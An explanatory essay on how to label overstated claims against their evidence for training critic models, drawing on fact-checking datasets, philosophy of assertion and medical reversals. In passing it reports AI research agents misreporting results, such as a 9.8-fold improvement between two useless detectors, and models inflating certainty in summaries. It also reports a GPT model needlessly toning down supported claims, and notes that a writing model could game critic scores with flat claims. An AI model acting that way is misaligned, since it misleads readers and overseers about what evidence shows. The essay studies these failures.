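# Labelling overstated claims against their evidence: when a strengthened claim is warranted

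## What is overstatement, and how are training examples of it made?

Overstatement is claiming more than the evidence supports. A press officer who describes a correlation as a cause overstates, and so does a student who copies a cautious finding but omits the "may". *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines overstatement in research papers as wording that makes a claim stronger than the paper's own evidence supports, and notes that such claims are rarely outright false. Language models now write many summaries and research reports, which often overstate the evidence. Researchers would like other models to detect these overstatements, and those models need labelled examples to learn from.

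Suppose a summary of medical research contains the sentence "The drug probably reduces migraine days". This is a *claim*, a single assertion that evidence can support to a greater or lesser degree. The word "probably" is a *hedge*, a word or phrase that lowers the certainty of a claim. "May" and "suggests" are also hedges. Removing the hedge produces "The drug reduces migraine days", which is a *strengthened claim*, an edited version that asserts more than the original.

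Whether either sentence goes too far depends on the *evidence base*, the stated body of evidence against which someone judges the claim. It can be a cited passage, a whole paper or the log of a computer experiment. For the migraine drug, imagine three possibilities:

- **Strong:** several large trials with consistent results.
- **Moderate:** trials with some limitations.
- **Weak:** one small, flawed trial.

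The two sentences stay the same, word for word, whichever of these lies behind them.

A claim is *warranted* if it asserts no more than its evidence base supports, and *overstated* if it asserts more. It is *understated* if it asserts clearly less than its evidence base supports. None of these terms depends on whether the claim is true. A *critic* is a model trained to flag or score overstated claims.

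A critic has to look at the evidence to tell whether a claim is overstated. Counting hedges is not enough, because writers can express doubt without them. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which is uncertain but contains no hedge word. Confident language does not establish that a claim is overstated either, as Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*.

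*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI systems that run experiments and write them up, gives an example. One system compared two programs for detecting objects in images. The first scored 0.015 and the second 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a usable detector needs far more than 0.5. The system's report claimed a 9.8-fold improvement. The arithmetic is correct and the claim looks like any other good result, so a reader can tell that neither detector works only by checking the scores.

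### Why real examples are expensive

Language models produce many overstatements that could be collected as training examples. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked language models to paraphrase and simplify scientific and medical sentences, and found that most of the models raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist had listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray, and the model's paraphrase gave the disease as the explanation. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, evaluated seven AI research systems, which read many documents and write a report with citations. A model judge compared each conclusion with the cited documents and scored the mismatch from 1 (none) to 5. On each of four question sets, at least 22 percent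 of every system's conclusions scored 3 or above. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93 percent.

Identifying which claims are overstated takes the most work. To check whether a GPT model was right to tone down claims in computer science papers, Liao and colleagues had two PhD students independently read the full papers and judge 58 claims. The students agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.83 depending on the question (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But all that reading produced only 58 labelled claims, and a critic may need thousands.

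Liao and colleagues also tried automating the labelling. They gave a model judge an "evidence sheet" for each paper, listing its methods and results without the authors' interpretations, and had it label all 482 claims in their sample. Two other PhD students then labelled 40 of the same claims. The students agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels they checked, and with none of the 12 "overstated" ones. Twelve is a small sample, but a judge whose "overstated" labels are all wrong is no use for collecting overstated claims. The researchers drew no conclusions from its labels.

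More elaborate labelling helps, up to a point. For *RIGOURATE*, James and colleagues collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Eight models searched each paper for relevant evidence and scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review. This produced about 160,000 scores for training. As a check, two PhD-level evaluators rated 30 claims, and agreement between their ratings and the models' scores was 0.62 on a scale similar to kappa. That agreement is respectable, but the method required eight models, a whole paper per claim and public peer reviews, which most kinds of writing lack.

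Two annotators used the five-point scale of Singha Roy and colleagues to score the same 73 claims. They chose the same score for 58 percent of the claims and were almost always within a point of each other. Getting reliable labels therefore requires several people to read the same evidence and then settle their differences.

### Editing true claims to get false ones

Researchers in automated fact-checking faced a similar shortage earlier. They wanted pairs of claims and documents with labels such as "supports" and "refutes", but experts who could read the documents were scarce, so the researchers altered claims that a document supports.

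Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, did this for biomedicine. They used a model to turn sentences that cite another paper into short claims, and added each claim to the training set as "supported" by the cited paper's abstract. To make refuted claims, their program replaced a medical term in the claim with closely related terms of the same type from a large medical vocabulary. It kept the fluent version that another model scored as most contradictory to the original claim, and they labelled that version "refutes" against the same abstract. A fact-checking model trained on this material reached about 90 percent of the performance of one trained on manually written claims.

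False claims are also hard to find in published papers, since authors and reviewers try to keep them out. In *SCITAB*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 872 real claims about tables in computer science papers and told it to reverse their meaning with as few edits as possible. The small edits were meant to avoid a problem in SciFact, an older dataset whose makers had reversed claims by hand. Lu and colleagues sampled 100 of SciFact's refuted claims and found that 85 had merely gained a negation word such as "not", so a model could score well on those without reading any evidence. For their own data, they had annotators check whether the table alone supported each original claim and refuted its rewrite.

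Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) relied more heavily on the edit when they built *SciClaimHunt*, a set of roughly 109,000 claims. They made the refuted claims by telling a Llama model to write negations that were "surely false", by changing numbers, by swapping named terms, and by attaching a true claim to a different paper. The label followed from the manipulation, and four annotators checked a sample of 100 claims for quality. Attaching a claim to a different paper is a dubious way to make a refutation, because a paper on another subject has no bearing on the claim.

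More recent work tends to check its examples. The pipeline in *CECOR* (2026) keeps an altered claim only after confirming that it contradicts the original evidence. For *SynClaimEval* (2025), three annotators checked the labels of machine-written claims against the source documents and agreed with 97 to 99 percent of the labels.

An advantage of reversing a claim is that the new label follows logically from the original one, as long as the original label is correct and the edit really did reverse the meaning. For example, if a table shows that program A is faster than program B, the same table refutes the sentence "B is faster than A".

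### The recipe for overstatement

The synthetic recipe for training a critic carries the same idea over from false claims to overstated ones. It has four steps.

1. Collect claims from existing text, such as abstracts, news stories or research summaries.
2. Have a language model strengthen each claim, by removing its hedges or by making it bolder in some other way, while leaving the rest of the sentence alone.
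3. Label the new version "overstated" and the original "acceptable".
4. Train the critic on both.

The recipe turns ten thousand claims into twenty thousand labelled examples with just some model calls, and the two labels are equally common. Both members of a pair share a topic and most of their words, so the critic cannot rely on subject matter to tell them apart. Whoever runs the recipe also knows what changed in each pair, which is not the case for naturally occurring overstatements.

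No published critic seems to follow these four steps exactly, but the editing step has a close precedent. Belem and colleagues took 400 scientific findings and had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make minimal edits to the words that express certainty, producing a more certain, a less certain and an equally certain version of each. They did this only to test whether automatic measures could identify which of two versions sounded more certain, and nobody labelled the more certain versions "overstated". Step 3 goes further because it treats a claim that is stronger than the original as stronger than the evidence.

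An *edit-based label* depends only on how the text was made, while an *evidence-relative label* comes from comparing the claim with its evidence base. An edited claim can also have an evidence-relative label. James and colleagues took a claim from a paper about how a language model's internal representations change during training, and wrote variants of it by hand, with edits like those in the recipe, while keeping the evidence fixed. Their trained critic then scored each variant against that evidence. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, since the paper offered measurements and plots but no proof. A version that presented the effect as one of several, and only as something the observations "suggest", scored 0.1.

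### Five ways to strengthen a claim

Removing a hedge is the simplest way to strengthen a claim, and there are at least four others. The list below follows ForceBench, a test set that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*. The examples in the list are invented.

| What changes | Original | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Relation: a link becomes a cause | Night work is associated with weight gain. | Night work causes weight gain. |
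| Certainty: a possibility becomes a fact | The new valve may prevent leaks. | The new valve prevents leaks. |
| Scope: a limited group becomes a general one | The scheme raised marks in two rural schools. | The scheme raised marks in schools nationwide. |
| Time: a dated finding becomes a current one | In 2021 the lake was free of the parasite. | The lake is free of the parasite. |
| Number: a range becomes an exact figure | The filter removes 60 to 80 percent of dust. | The filter removes 80 percent of dust. |

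The two sentences in the migraine pair differ only in certainty. A critic trained only on such pairs may learn nothing about the kinds of overstatement in the night-worker and lake pairs, where the edit removes no hedge. Every pair keeps the same subject and basic finding. If the edited valve sentence added that the valve also saves fuel, it would make a new, unsupported claim rather than strengthen the original one.

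### The assumption in the third step

Step 3 assigns two labels at once, and each depends on something that nobody has checked. Take a single one of the five dimensions, say certainty, and think of wordings as points on a line from weak to strong. Write *s* for the strength of the original claim, *s′* for the strength of the edited one, and *w* for the strongest wording that the evidence base supports. The label "acceptable" is right if the original does not go past the limit, so *s* ≤ *w*. The label "overstated" is right if the edited claim does, so *s′* > *w*. Both labels are right only when

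*s* ≤ *w* < *s′*.

The recipe assumes that the evidence supports the original claim but not the strengthened one. For the migraine drug, this means that the trials support "probably reduces" but not "reduces".

The edit guarantees only that *s* < *s′* and gives no information about *w*. The analogy with reversed claims fails here, because evidence that supports a sentence must count against its opposite but may also support a stronger version of it. Whenever *w* lies outside the gap between *s* and *s′*, exactly one of the two labels is wrong.

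## When is a strong claim warranted, and is that the same as being true?

The limit *w* is a single point only as long as claims differ in one respect, and most claims differ in several. Suppose an invented drug has two studies behind it. In one, doctors gave adults either the drug or a placebo at random, and blood pressure fell in the group on the drug. In the other, researchers went through medical records and found lower blood pressure in the adults and children who took the drug, which could have some other cause. Three claims are tempting:

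- A: The drug lowers blood pressure in adults.
- B: Adults and children who take the drug tend to have lower blood pressure.
- C: The drug lowers blood pressure in adults and children.

The evidence supports both A and B, but neither claim is stronger overall, because A is stronger on causality and B is stronger on scope. Claim strength is therefore a *partial order*. One claim is at least as strong as another only if it is at least as strong on every dimension, so some pairs can't be ranked. This can happen even when two claims differ on only one dimension. "Night work causes weight gain in nurses" and "Night work causes weight gain in pilots" differ only in scope, but they can't be ranked because neither group contains the other.

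Claim C is stronger than both A and B, and neither study supports it. Yet C would pass if someone checked each dimension separately, because there is support for a causal claim and, separately, for a claim about children. A claim therefore has to be compared with whole claims. It is warranted if the evidence supports at least one claim that is at least as strong on every dimension.

*M* is the set of strongest claims that the evidence supports, here A and B. The label "acceptable" is right for an original claim when at least one member of *M* is at least as strong as that claim, and "overstated" is right for a strengthened claim when no member is. If claims vary only in certainty, *M* has one member and the test reduces to *s* ≤ *w* < *s′*.

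A partial order also causes a problem in the editing step. If a model deletes "probably" and in the same edit narrows "adults" to "adults over 60", the new claim is neither stronger nor weaker than the original, but the recipe still labels it "overstated".

### Evidence as a licence

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, works this idea out in detail for AI systems that do research. Li's worry is that such systems test a hypothesis successfully and then report something larger than the test supports. In Li's terms, evidence *licenses* some claims and withholds others. Every claim has requirements, which depend on the field, and every body of evidence gives a claim a certain amount of support. The evidence *E* licenses the claim *C* if the support covers the requirements:

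support(*E*, *C*) ≥ requirements(*C*).

A claim and the support for it each have several dimensions. Li lists seven for the support: how directly the test bears on the claim, whether the test was independent of the system that proposed the claim, whether others can reproduce it, the size of the effect, how well the test isolates a cause, how far the result carries over to other settings, and any failures or counterexamples. A large effect in one laboratory therefore may not be enough to warrant a claim about patients in general.

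If evidence licenses a claim, it also licenses every weaker version of that claim. A writer can find the strongest licensed claims by listing the intended claim and all its weaker versions, removing those the evidence does not license, and keeping each remaining claim that has no stronger version of it left. Applied to C, this procedure returns A and B. The writer may report either or both, but not merge them back into C. Li also adds a minimal claim, roughly "this is only a proposal", which is always licensed, so the procedure always returns at least one claim.

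One of Li's worked examples is Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses. It proposed existing drugs as candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them then acted against tumour cells in laboratory tests guided by experts. The warranted claim includes the candidates, the cell lines and the experts. It is stronger than "the system had some ideas" but much weaker than "the system discovered new treatments", which an enthusiastic summary might claim. Another example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that many people credited with 43 new materials. The robots made real compounds, but whether those compounds were new depends on identifying their crystal structures correctly and checking them against databases.

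Li's paper is conceptual and has no annotated data. Its formulas can't be applied until people in a field write down what each kind of claim requires, and Li offers only a template for this, a ladder of seven levels from "AI proposed a candidate" up to claims that a drug or material is ready for use. The procedure can only weaken claims, so it leaves understated ones unchanged. To catch those, a labeller has to check separately whether the evidence warrants a clearly stronger claim.

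### Four combinations of truth and warrant

A licensed claim can still be false. Li notes that a claim can also be true before anyone has evidence for it, and that researchers may have to withdraw a licensed claim when better evidence arrives. The history of blood sugar control in intensive care includes cases of both.

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those who do are more likely to die. In 2001 Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit, in which doctors used insulin to keep one group's blood sugar within a narrow, nearly normal range (*Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*). *Perioperative Glucose Control in Neurosurgical Patients* gives mortality as 4.6 percent in that group and 8 percent in the other. The same team then ran a trial of 1,200 non-surgical patients and found no reduction in mortality.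 Tight control of blood sugar still spread quickly. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that in 2007 and 2008 two American professional bodies recommended it for the critically ill in general, citing "grade A evidence".

The next large trial, NICE-SUGAR, appeared in 2009. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* reports that it enrolled 6,104 surgical and non-surgical patients, and more of them died under tight control than under ordinary care. If the later trials are right, this history provides an example for each of the four boxes.

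| | Warranted | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 2011: "Tight control does not lower mortality in intensive care." | 2002, from a doctor with a hunch: "Tight control does not lower mortality in intensive care." |
| **False** | 2002: "Tight control lowers mortality in surgical intensive care." | 2008: "Tight control lowers mortality in the critically ill." |

The doctor with the hunch is invented. The two sentences in the top row have the same wording but different evidence behind them. In 2002 the one relevant trial suggested the opposite, so the doctor made a lucky guess.

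The bottom right claim was too broad for its evidence before it turned out to be false. In *Intensive insulin therapy and mortality in critically ill patients* (2008), published a year before NICE-SUGAR, Treggiari, Karir and colleagues pointed out that only one randomised trial had shown a clear benefit, and that most of its patients had just had heart surgery.

The bottom left claim is open to dispute. It matches the population of a large randomised trial with a substantial effect, but a strict judge could say that a trial at a single hospital supports only "probably lowers". The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives a clearer everyday example. Someone looks out of the window in winter, sees white ground and says that there is snow outside, but a film crew has covered the ground with foam. The claim is false, although the evidence is as good as evidence for snow usually gets.

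Doctors have adopted many practices that later trials overturned. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) identified 396 *medical reversals* among 3,017 randomised trials. A medical reversal is a practice already in use that a trial found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. About one in four of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices ended in a reversal. The share was lower in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices.

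Some of the 396 practices on the list rested on claims that were already overstated before the reversal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or they could show that people used it outside trials, however weak the evidence was. Some groups recommended vitamin A for newborns in poor countries when the World Health Organization considered the evidence insufficient. Stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings although hardly anyone had tested them in patients with a recent stroke. When investigators tested them, 10 percent of the patients with stockings developed clots in the legs, against 10.5 percent of those without. The reversals are also of mixed quality, since systematic reviews confirmed 53 percent of them and were inconclusive or missing for the rest. Anyone who wants examples of warranted but false claims for a training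 set has to check the evidence that existed before each reversal.

### What entitles a speaker to say something flatly

A *flat* assertion is one made without a hedge, such as "The drug reduces migraine days". Philosophers have argued for decades about what a speaker needs before making one, and their answers lead to different labels.

Williamson (1996), in *Knowing and asserting*, argues that one must assert something only if one knows it, and that this rule makes assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is. The best-known argument for the rule uses lotteries. *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) describes a draw with 20 million tickets and one winner. Before the result is out, it seems fine to tell a ticket holder "It's probably a loser", or even that this is quite certain, but it seems wrong to say simply "It's a loser", although the chance of error is one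 in 20 million. The knowledge rule explains why it seems wrong, because nobody knows yet that the ticket lost.

Ordinary conversation also gives the rule some support. People challenge an assertion by asking "How do you know?", and a speaker who has no answer usually retreats to "I think so". "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, though it could easily be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* covers these arguments and the main objections to them.

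Williamson also argues that the problem isn't specific to lotteries. Suppose an expert who knows the answer to a yes-or-no question hands out a million slips of paper, one with the right answer and the rest with the wrong one. Yours says "no". The probability that the answer is "yes" is 999,999 in a million, but you still aren't entitled to state "yes" as a fact. If that is right, high probability alone is never enough to warrant a flat claim. For example, when 99 percent of patients survive an operation, "This patient will almost certainly survive" is acceptable, but deleting "almost certainly" makes it an overstatement.

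But knowledge requires truth, which makes the rule awkward for labelling. The person at the window broke the rule by saying that there was snow. Williamson replies that the speaker has an excuse, because it was reasonable to think that the rule was satisfied. But a labeller who applied the rule strictly would still have to find out about the film crew.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge rule because people sometimes assert what they do not know "without being subject to criticism in any relevant sense". One of Lackey's cases is a schoolteacher whose religious faith keeps her from believing in evolution. She knows how strong the scientific evidence is, so she tells her class that humans evolved. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. Lackey concludes that an assertion needs to be *reasonable to believe*, whether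 or not the speaker believes it. This standard suits a critic, which has a claim and some evidence but no access to the writer's beliefs. If the writer is a language model, it may be unclear whether the writer has any beliefs.

Igor Douven's rule, which is close to Lackey's, is that an assertion must be *rationally credible*. In *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, Simion reviews the argument that this rule is simpler than the knowledge rule, explains the linguistic evidence equally well and better accommodates acceptable assertions that fall short of knowledge. Douven explains the absurd sentence about dogs by arguing that no one could rationally believe it. The rule is weaker on lotteries. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lackey's and Douven's rules both permit "Your ticket lost", so both philosophers need a separate explanation of why it sounds wrong.

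Matthew Weiner defends a different rule, the truth rule, which requires only that an assertion be true. Coffman's *would-be knowledge* rule requires evidence good enough that the speaker would know the claim if it were true. The table applies each rule to three flat assertions. The ticket in the last column did lose.

| Rule | "There is snow outside" (it is foam) | A lucky guess | "Your ticket lost", on the odds alone |
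|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Breach | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Knowledge | Breach, with an excuse | Breach | Breach |
| Reasonable to believe, or rationally credible | Acceptable | Breach | Acceptable |
| Would-be knowledge | Acceptable | Breach | Breach |

Would-be knowledge seems the best standard for labelling overstatement. A critic can apply it without deciding whether the claim is true, and it still separates "will survive" from "will almost certainly survive". It is also closer to Williamson's rule than it looks. In the snow example, the assertion is an excusable breach of Williamson's rule but proper under would-be knowledge. A critic who has only the claim and the evidence could not act on that difference, because an excusable breach and a proper assertion would look the same to them.

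As evidence, clinical trials fall somewhere between looking out of a window and counting lottery tickets. If trial statistics yield only odds, hardly any unqualified claim about a drug would be warranted, and a labeller would have to mark much of the medical literature as overstated. Most doctors would say that several large, consistent trials are enough to know that a drug works. Whether one trial is enough depends on where the field draws the line, which is why the 2002 claim about surgical patients is hard to label. Philosophical theory doesn't provide that line, so whoever writes the labelling instructions has to set it.

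Annotators may also find it difficult to ignore the truth once they know it. In experiments by the philosopher John Turri, ordinary people said that a speaker should not make a false assertion, even when the speaker had good reason to believe it. An annotator who remembers how NICE-SUGAR came out may therefore mark the 2002 claim as overstated because of that result rather than the evidence available at the time. It is safer to show annotators only that earlier evidence.

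### Do higher stakes call for more evidence?

A review of Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses two men who are about to board the same train. Matt has little at stake in whether it is the express. Jeremy has to get a payment to his bookmaker and will lose a finger if he takes the slow train. Most people think that Jeremy should check before boarding. Fantl and McGrath conclude that Matt may know the train is the express while Jeremy does not know it until he investigates further, because the amount of evidence needed for knowledge depends partly on what is at risk.

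Other philosophers keep the standard of evidence fixed. They hold that Jeremy has as much right as Matt to say "This is the express", and that his reason to check is prudence. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* describes wide agreement that a decision can rest on impeccable evidence and still be unreasonable for other reasons. Sanford Goldberg takes a third position, that the standard varies with what speaker and listener can reasonably expect of each other, including what the listener needs the information for; a reader of prescribing guidelines, for example, expects more than a friend in conversation does.

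If stakes change the standard, the claim "The drug reduces migraine days" can be acceptable in a chat and overstated in a guideline, even on the same evidence. A critic that receives only the claim and the evidence cannot learn the difference, and its training data will contain contradictory labels. The simplest remedy is to fix one standard for each field and tell the annotators what it is. Li's licences already allow for this because their requirements are set by field. For example, a claim that a drug is ready for patients requires evidence of safety that a claim about cells does not.

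A hospital that fears mistakes can set the critic to flag claims at a lower level of suspicion without changing any labels. This catches more doubtful claims, but a claim that comfortably meets the ordinary standard will still get a low suspicion score and pass, even where regulators would demand a second trial. Fields that require stronger evidence therefore need their own labels.

### Should a critic ever flag a true statement?

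A reader of a medical summary mostly wants to know what is true. Training a critic to flag true sentences may therefore seem perverse, and a writer who obeys it will replace informative truths with weaker ones. Weiner's truth rule gives this objection a credible basis. He defends the rule by noting that people often predict things they do not strictly know, and nobody minds if the prediction comes true.

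First, the labeller often cannot tell what is true. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) compiled 45,134 clinical claims with separate labels for truth and strength of evidence, and had to mark the truth of 30,568 as uncertain. Many interesting claims are new, and the facts may take years to emerge. A labeller using the best available view of the truth would have marked "Tight control lowers mortality in surgical intensive care" acceptable in 2002 and wrong in 2009, though neither the sentence nor the 2001 trial had changed.

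Labels based on truth also reward guessing. Suppose two AI systems read the same small, inconclusive trial, and one reports that the drug works while the other reports that it does not. A truth-based label marks one claim correct and the other wrong, though both systems guessed. A critic trained on such labels cannot learn anything useful from the pair, because the evidence does not show which guess was right. If developers then use the critic's scores to train a writing model, the model can score better by making flat claims whenever they are likely enough to be true. If it makes 100 flat claims, each with a 60 percent chance of being true, about 60 pass under truth-based labels. None pass under evidence-relative labels, so the model does better by writing "probably".

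A defender of the truth rule can answer that speakers should have evidence because they ought to say what is true. If so, the defender also wants evidence-relative labels, at least in practice. Williamson doubts this explanation. If evidence mattered only as a protection against falsehood, it should be harmless to say flatly that a lottery ticket did not win when the risk of being wrong is one in a million and nobody cares about the ticket, yet people still object to the claim. Not everyone shares that intuition, and some philosophers hold that an assertion needs no more backing than an ordinary belief. The argument against rewarding luck does not depend on that intuition.

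A flag means only that the evidence supplied does not support the wording, which is a milder verdict than the objection assumes. A writer can respond by weakening the claim or, as Li points out, by finding more evidence. If someone has already shown that the claim is true, the writer can keep it and cite that work.

The objection is strongest for common knowledge. A report on kidney disease may say without a citation that most people have two kidneys, and the passages it cites for other claims may never mention the number. A critic that judges only by those passages will flag the sentence, which helps nobody. Williamson himself says it is silly to ask "How do you know?" when the questioner obviously knows too. The sensible fix is to count what every reader already knows as part of the evidence base, whether the rest of that base is a passage, a document or everything published.

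This exemption has to be narrow because a profession can be wrong about what it takes for granted. By 2008, intensive care units around the world practised tight glucose control, and many doctors would have thought it odd to ask for a citation. A workable rule is to exempt a claim only if a standard reference work clearly confirms it and the text's own conclusions do not depend on it. This rule would exempt the statement that people have two kidneys but not a claim about which treatment saves lives.

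## Why does strengthening a claim not always produce an overstatement?

Once a field has settled how much evidence an unhedged claim needs, each of the two claims in a training pair is either warranted or overstated. Only three of the four combinations are possible, because the strengthened claim can't be warranted if the original is overstated.

This follows from the rule that evidence which licenses a claim also licenses every weaker version of it. Li derives the rule from two conditions. A weaker claim never requires more support than a stronger one, and the same evidence never gives a weaker claim less support. Write *O* for the original and *S* for the strengthened claim. If the evidence *E* licenses *S*, then

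support(*E*, *O*) ≥ support(*E*, *S*) ≥ requirements(*S*) ≥ requirements(*O*),

so *E* licenses *O* as well.

When the evidence is strong, "The drug reduces migraine days" is a good summary. "The drug may reduce migraine days" is a poor one because it understates the evidence, but a critic of overstatement should not flag it.

### The three states in the migraine example

The table applies the recipe to the migraine pair under each of the three bodies of evidence. The recipe always labels the first sentence "acceptable" and the second "overstated".

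| Evidence | "The drug probably reduces migraine days" | "The drug reduces migraine days" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: several large, consistent trials | Warranted | Warranted | "Overstated" |
| Moderate: trials with some limitations | Warranted | Overstated | None |
| Weak: one small, flawed trial | Overstated | Overstated | "Acceptable" |

If the evidence for a claim is strong, a writer who added "probably" was more cautious than necessary, and deleting the word doesn't overstate the claim. Writers may hedge out of habit. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to look for hedges in journal articles and found them in nearly all the articles in most fields. The main exceptions were two journals, *Fractal and Fractional* and *Electronics*, perhaps because mathematical results don't need hedging. The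 count covers whole articles, so it can't show which hedges the evidence justified, but it is what we would expect if hedging is partly a convention.

Language models add unnecessary caution too. When Liao and colleagues asked GPT-6-astra to revise paragraphs to answer a reviewer's likely concerns, it toned down four claims that both annotators found fully supported by the papers. If the recipe started from one of these toned-down claims and restored the original wording, it would label a supported claim "overstated".

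With moderate evidence, both labels are right. Wang and colleagues kept only pairs of this kind for ForceBench. In one of them, the source passage reports evidence that men "may have been more susceptible" to the plague of 1361–1362. This supports the cautious claim but not the claim that men were more susceptible. In another, the passage reports that one Ebola patient infects around 1.5 to 2.0 people, which does not support the claim that the number is 2.0. The annotators rejected a pair if the passage already supported the stronger claim (the strong row of the table) or failed to support even the weaker one (the weak row).

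Some original claims were already overstated because their evidence was weak. Liao and colleagues found examples in papers written before ChatGPT existed. One paper explained a result without separating input length from other features of its datasets. Both annotators judged that 20 of the claims GPT-6-astra changed were overstated or contradicted by the papers' own results. The researchers chose mostly claims that the model had retracted, so this is not an estimate of how often papers contain overstated claims. The recipe would still label all 20 claims "acceptable" if it used them as originals.

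### Counting the wrong labels

Let *a* be the share of pairs in which both claims are warranted, *b* the share in which only the original is, and *c* the share in which both are overstated, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. Every pair contributes one "overstated" label and one "acceptable" label. A share *a* of the "overstated" labels is wrong, and so is a share *c* of the "acceptable" labels. Since there are equally many of each, the share of all labels that is wrong is

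(*a* + *c*) / 2.

Take 1,000 pairs with *a* = 0.20 and *c* = 0.10:

| State of the pair | Pairs | Wrong labels on strengthened claims | Wrong labels on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warranted | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Only the original warranted | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Both overstated | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

So 300 of the 2,000 labels, or 15 percent, are wrong. The shares are only illustrative, and real ones have to come from checking pairs against their evidence. The recipe also gets the overall balance wrong, since it labels 1,000 claims as warranted and 1,000 as overstated when 1,100 are warranted and 900 are overstated.

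Whether an original claim is overstated depends on its author, so no change to the editing step can reduce *c*. But *a* also depends on the size of the edit. If the model rewrote the migraine sentence as "The drug cures migraine in every patient", the "overstated" label would almost always be right. However, critics are needed mainly to catch smaller overstatements, and they would learn little about those from such crude examples. Taking claims only from careful authors should lower *c* but probably raises *a*, because careful authors more often claim less than their evidence supports.

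### Why the critic becomes a hedge detector

Because an edit-based label depends only on how the text was made, training rewards the critic for telling edited text from unedited text.

The wording alone often shows that a claim has been strengthened. Belem and colleagues examined the changes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made when asked to raise the certainty of scientific findings. The models replaced words such as "may", "appears" and "suggests" with "are", "confirms", "demonstrate" and "establish". Often they just added a *booster*, a word that expresses more certainty, such as "clearly" or "definitely". A critic trained on pairs like these can score well without checking the evidence, by learning to label claims containing "may" as acceptable and those containing "demonstrate" as overstated. If the edits also turn links into causes and dated findings into current ones, the critic can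 learn to treat "causes" and "currently" as signs of overstatement too.

Giving the critic the evidence does not help unless the labels change too. Suppose each migraine sentence comes with a description of the trials. "The drug reduces migraine days" is still labelled "overstated" even when the trials are large and consistent, so a critic that used this evidence correctly would be marked wrong. Both sentences in a pair come with the same evidence but have opposite labels, so the evidence alone can't predict the label.

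Evidence can still help the critic identify the original wording. If the evidence is the abstract the claim came from, and the abstract says "probably", the critic can learn to flag anything bolder. This would be useful for catching summaries that distort their source. But the critic would be comparing claims with the author's wording instead of the author's results, so it would pass every claim the author had already overstated. To change what the critic learns, someone has to label claims by comparing them with evidence, as James and colleagues did with their scores from 0 to 1.

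A test set made by the same recipe would hide the problem. Suppose a developer tests two critics on the 1,000 pairs above. One is a perfect hedge detector, and the other judges every claim correctly against its evidence. On the recipe's labels, the hedge detector scores 100 percent and the correct critic scores 85 percent, so a developer who trusts the test will choose the hedge detector. Judged against the evidence, the hedge detector is right 85 percent of the time, mostly because of the 700 pairs in which only the original is warranted. In the other 300 pairs, it gets exactly one of the two claims right, the same accuracy as guessing at random.

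### Evidence from similar training sets

No published critic seems to follow the recipe exactly, so the prediction that it would produce a hedge detector rests on similar cases. The closest is a fact-checking experiment in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026). They trained models to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient, using several training sets that differed only in their examples of insufficient evidence. One set used a fixed placeholder instead of evidence, and another used passages that were closely related to the claim but did not settle it.

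The model trained on placeholders recognised them perfectly, but when tested on related passages, it recognised none of them as insufficient. On 54 passages that people had confirmed to be insufficient, it gave the right answer an average probability of 1.3 percent. Training on related passages raised the share it recognised to 69 percent. Qiu and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model. Before any training on the task, it handled the difficult cases well, but training on placeholders made it fail like the others.

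The placeholder labels were correct and the models could see the evidence, but a shortcut was still enough to cause the damage. The overstatement recipe also allows a shortcut, and some of its labels penalise the right answer.

Wording can also give away the answer in natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) found that in one such dataset, the label was "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contained "nobody is". Researchers can look for such clues with a *claim-only baseline*, a classifier that sees the claim without its evidence. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports a similar test, in which a classifier was trained only on the second sentences of a human-written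 dataset. It chose the right one of three labels 72 percent of the time on that dataset and 88 percent of the time on examples written by GPT-4. Labels can therefore be easier to guess for model-written examples than for human-written ones.

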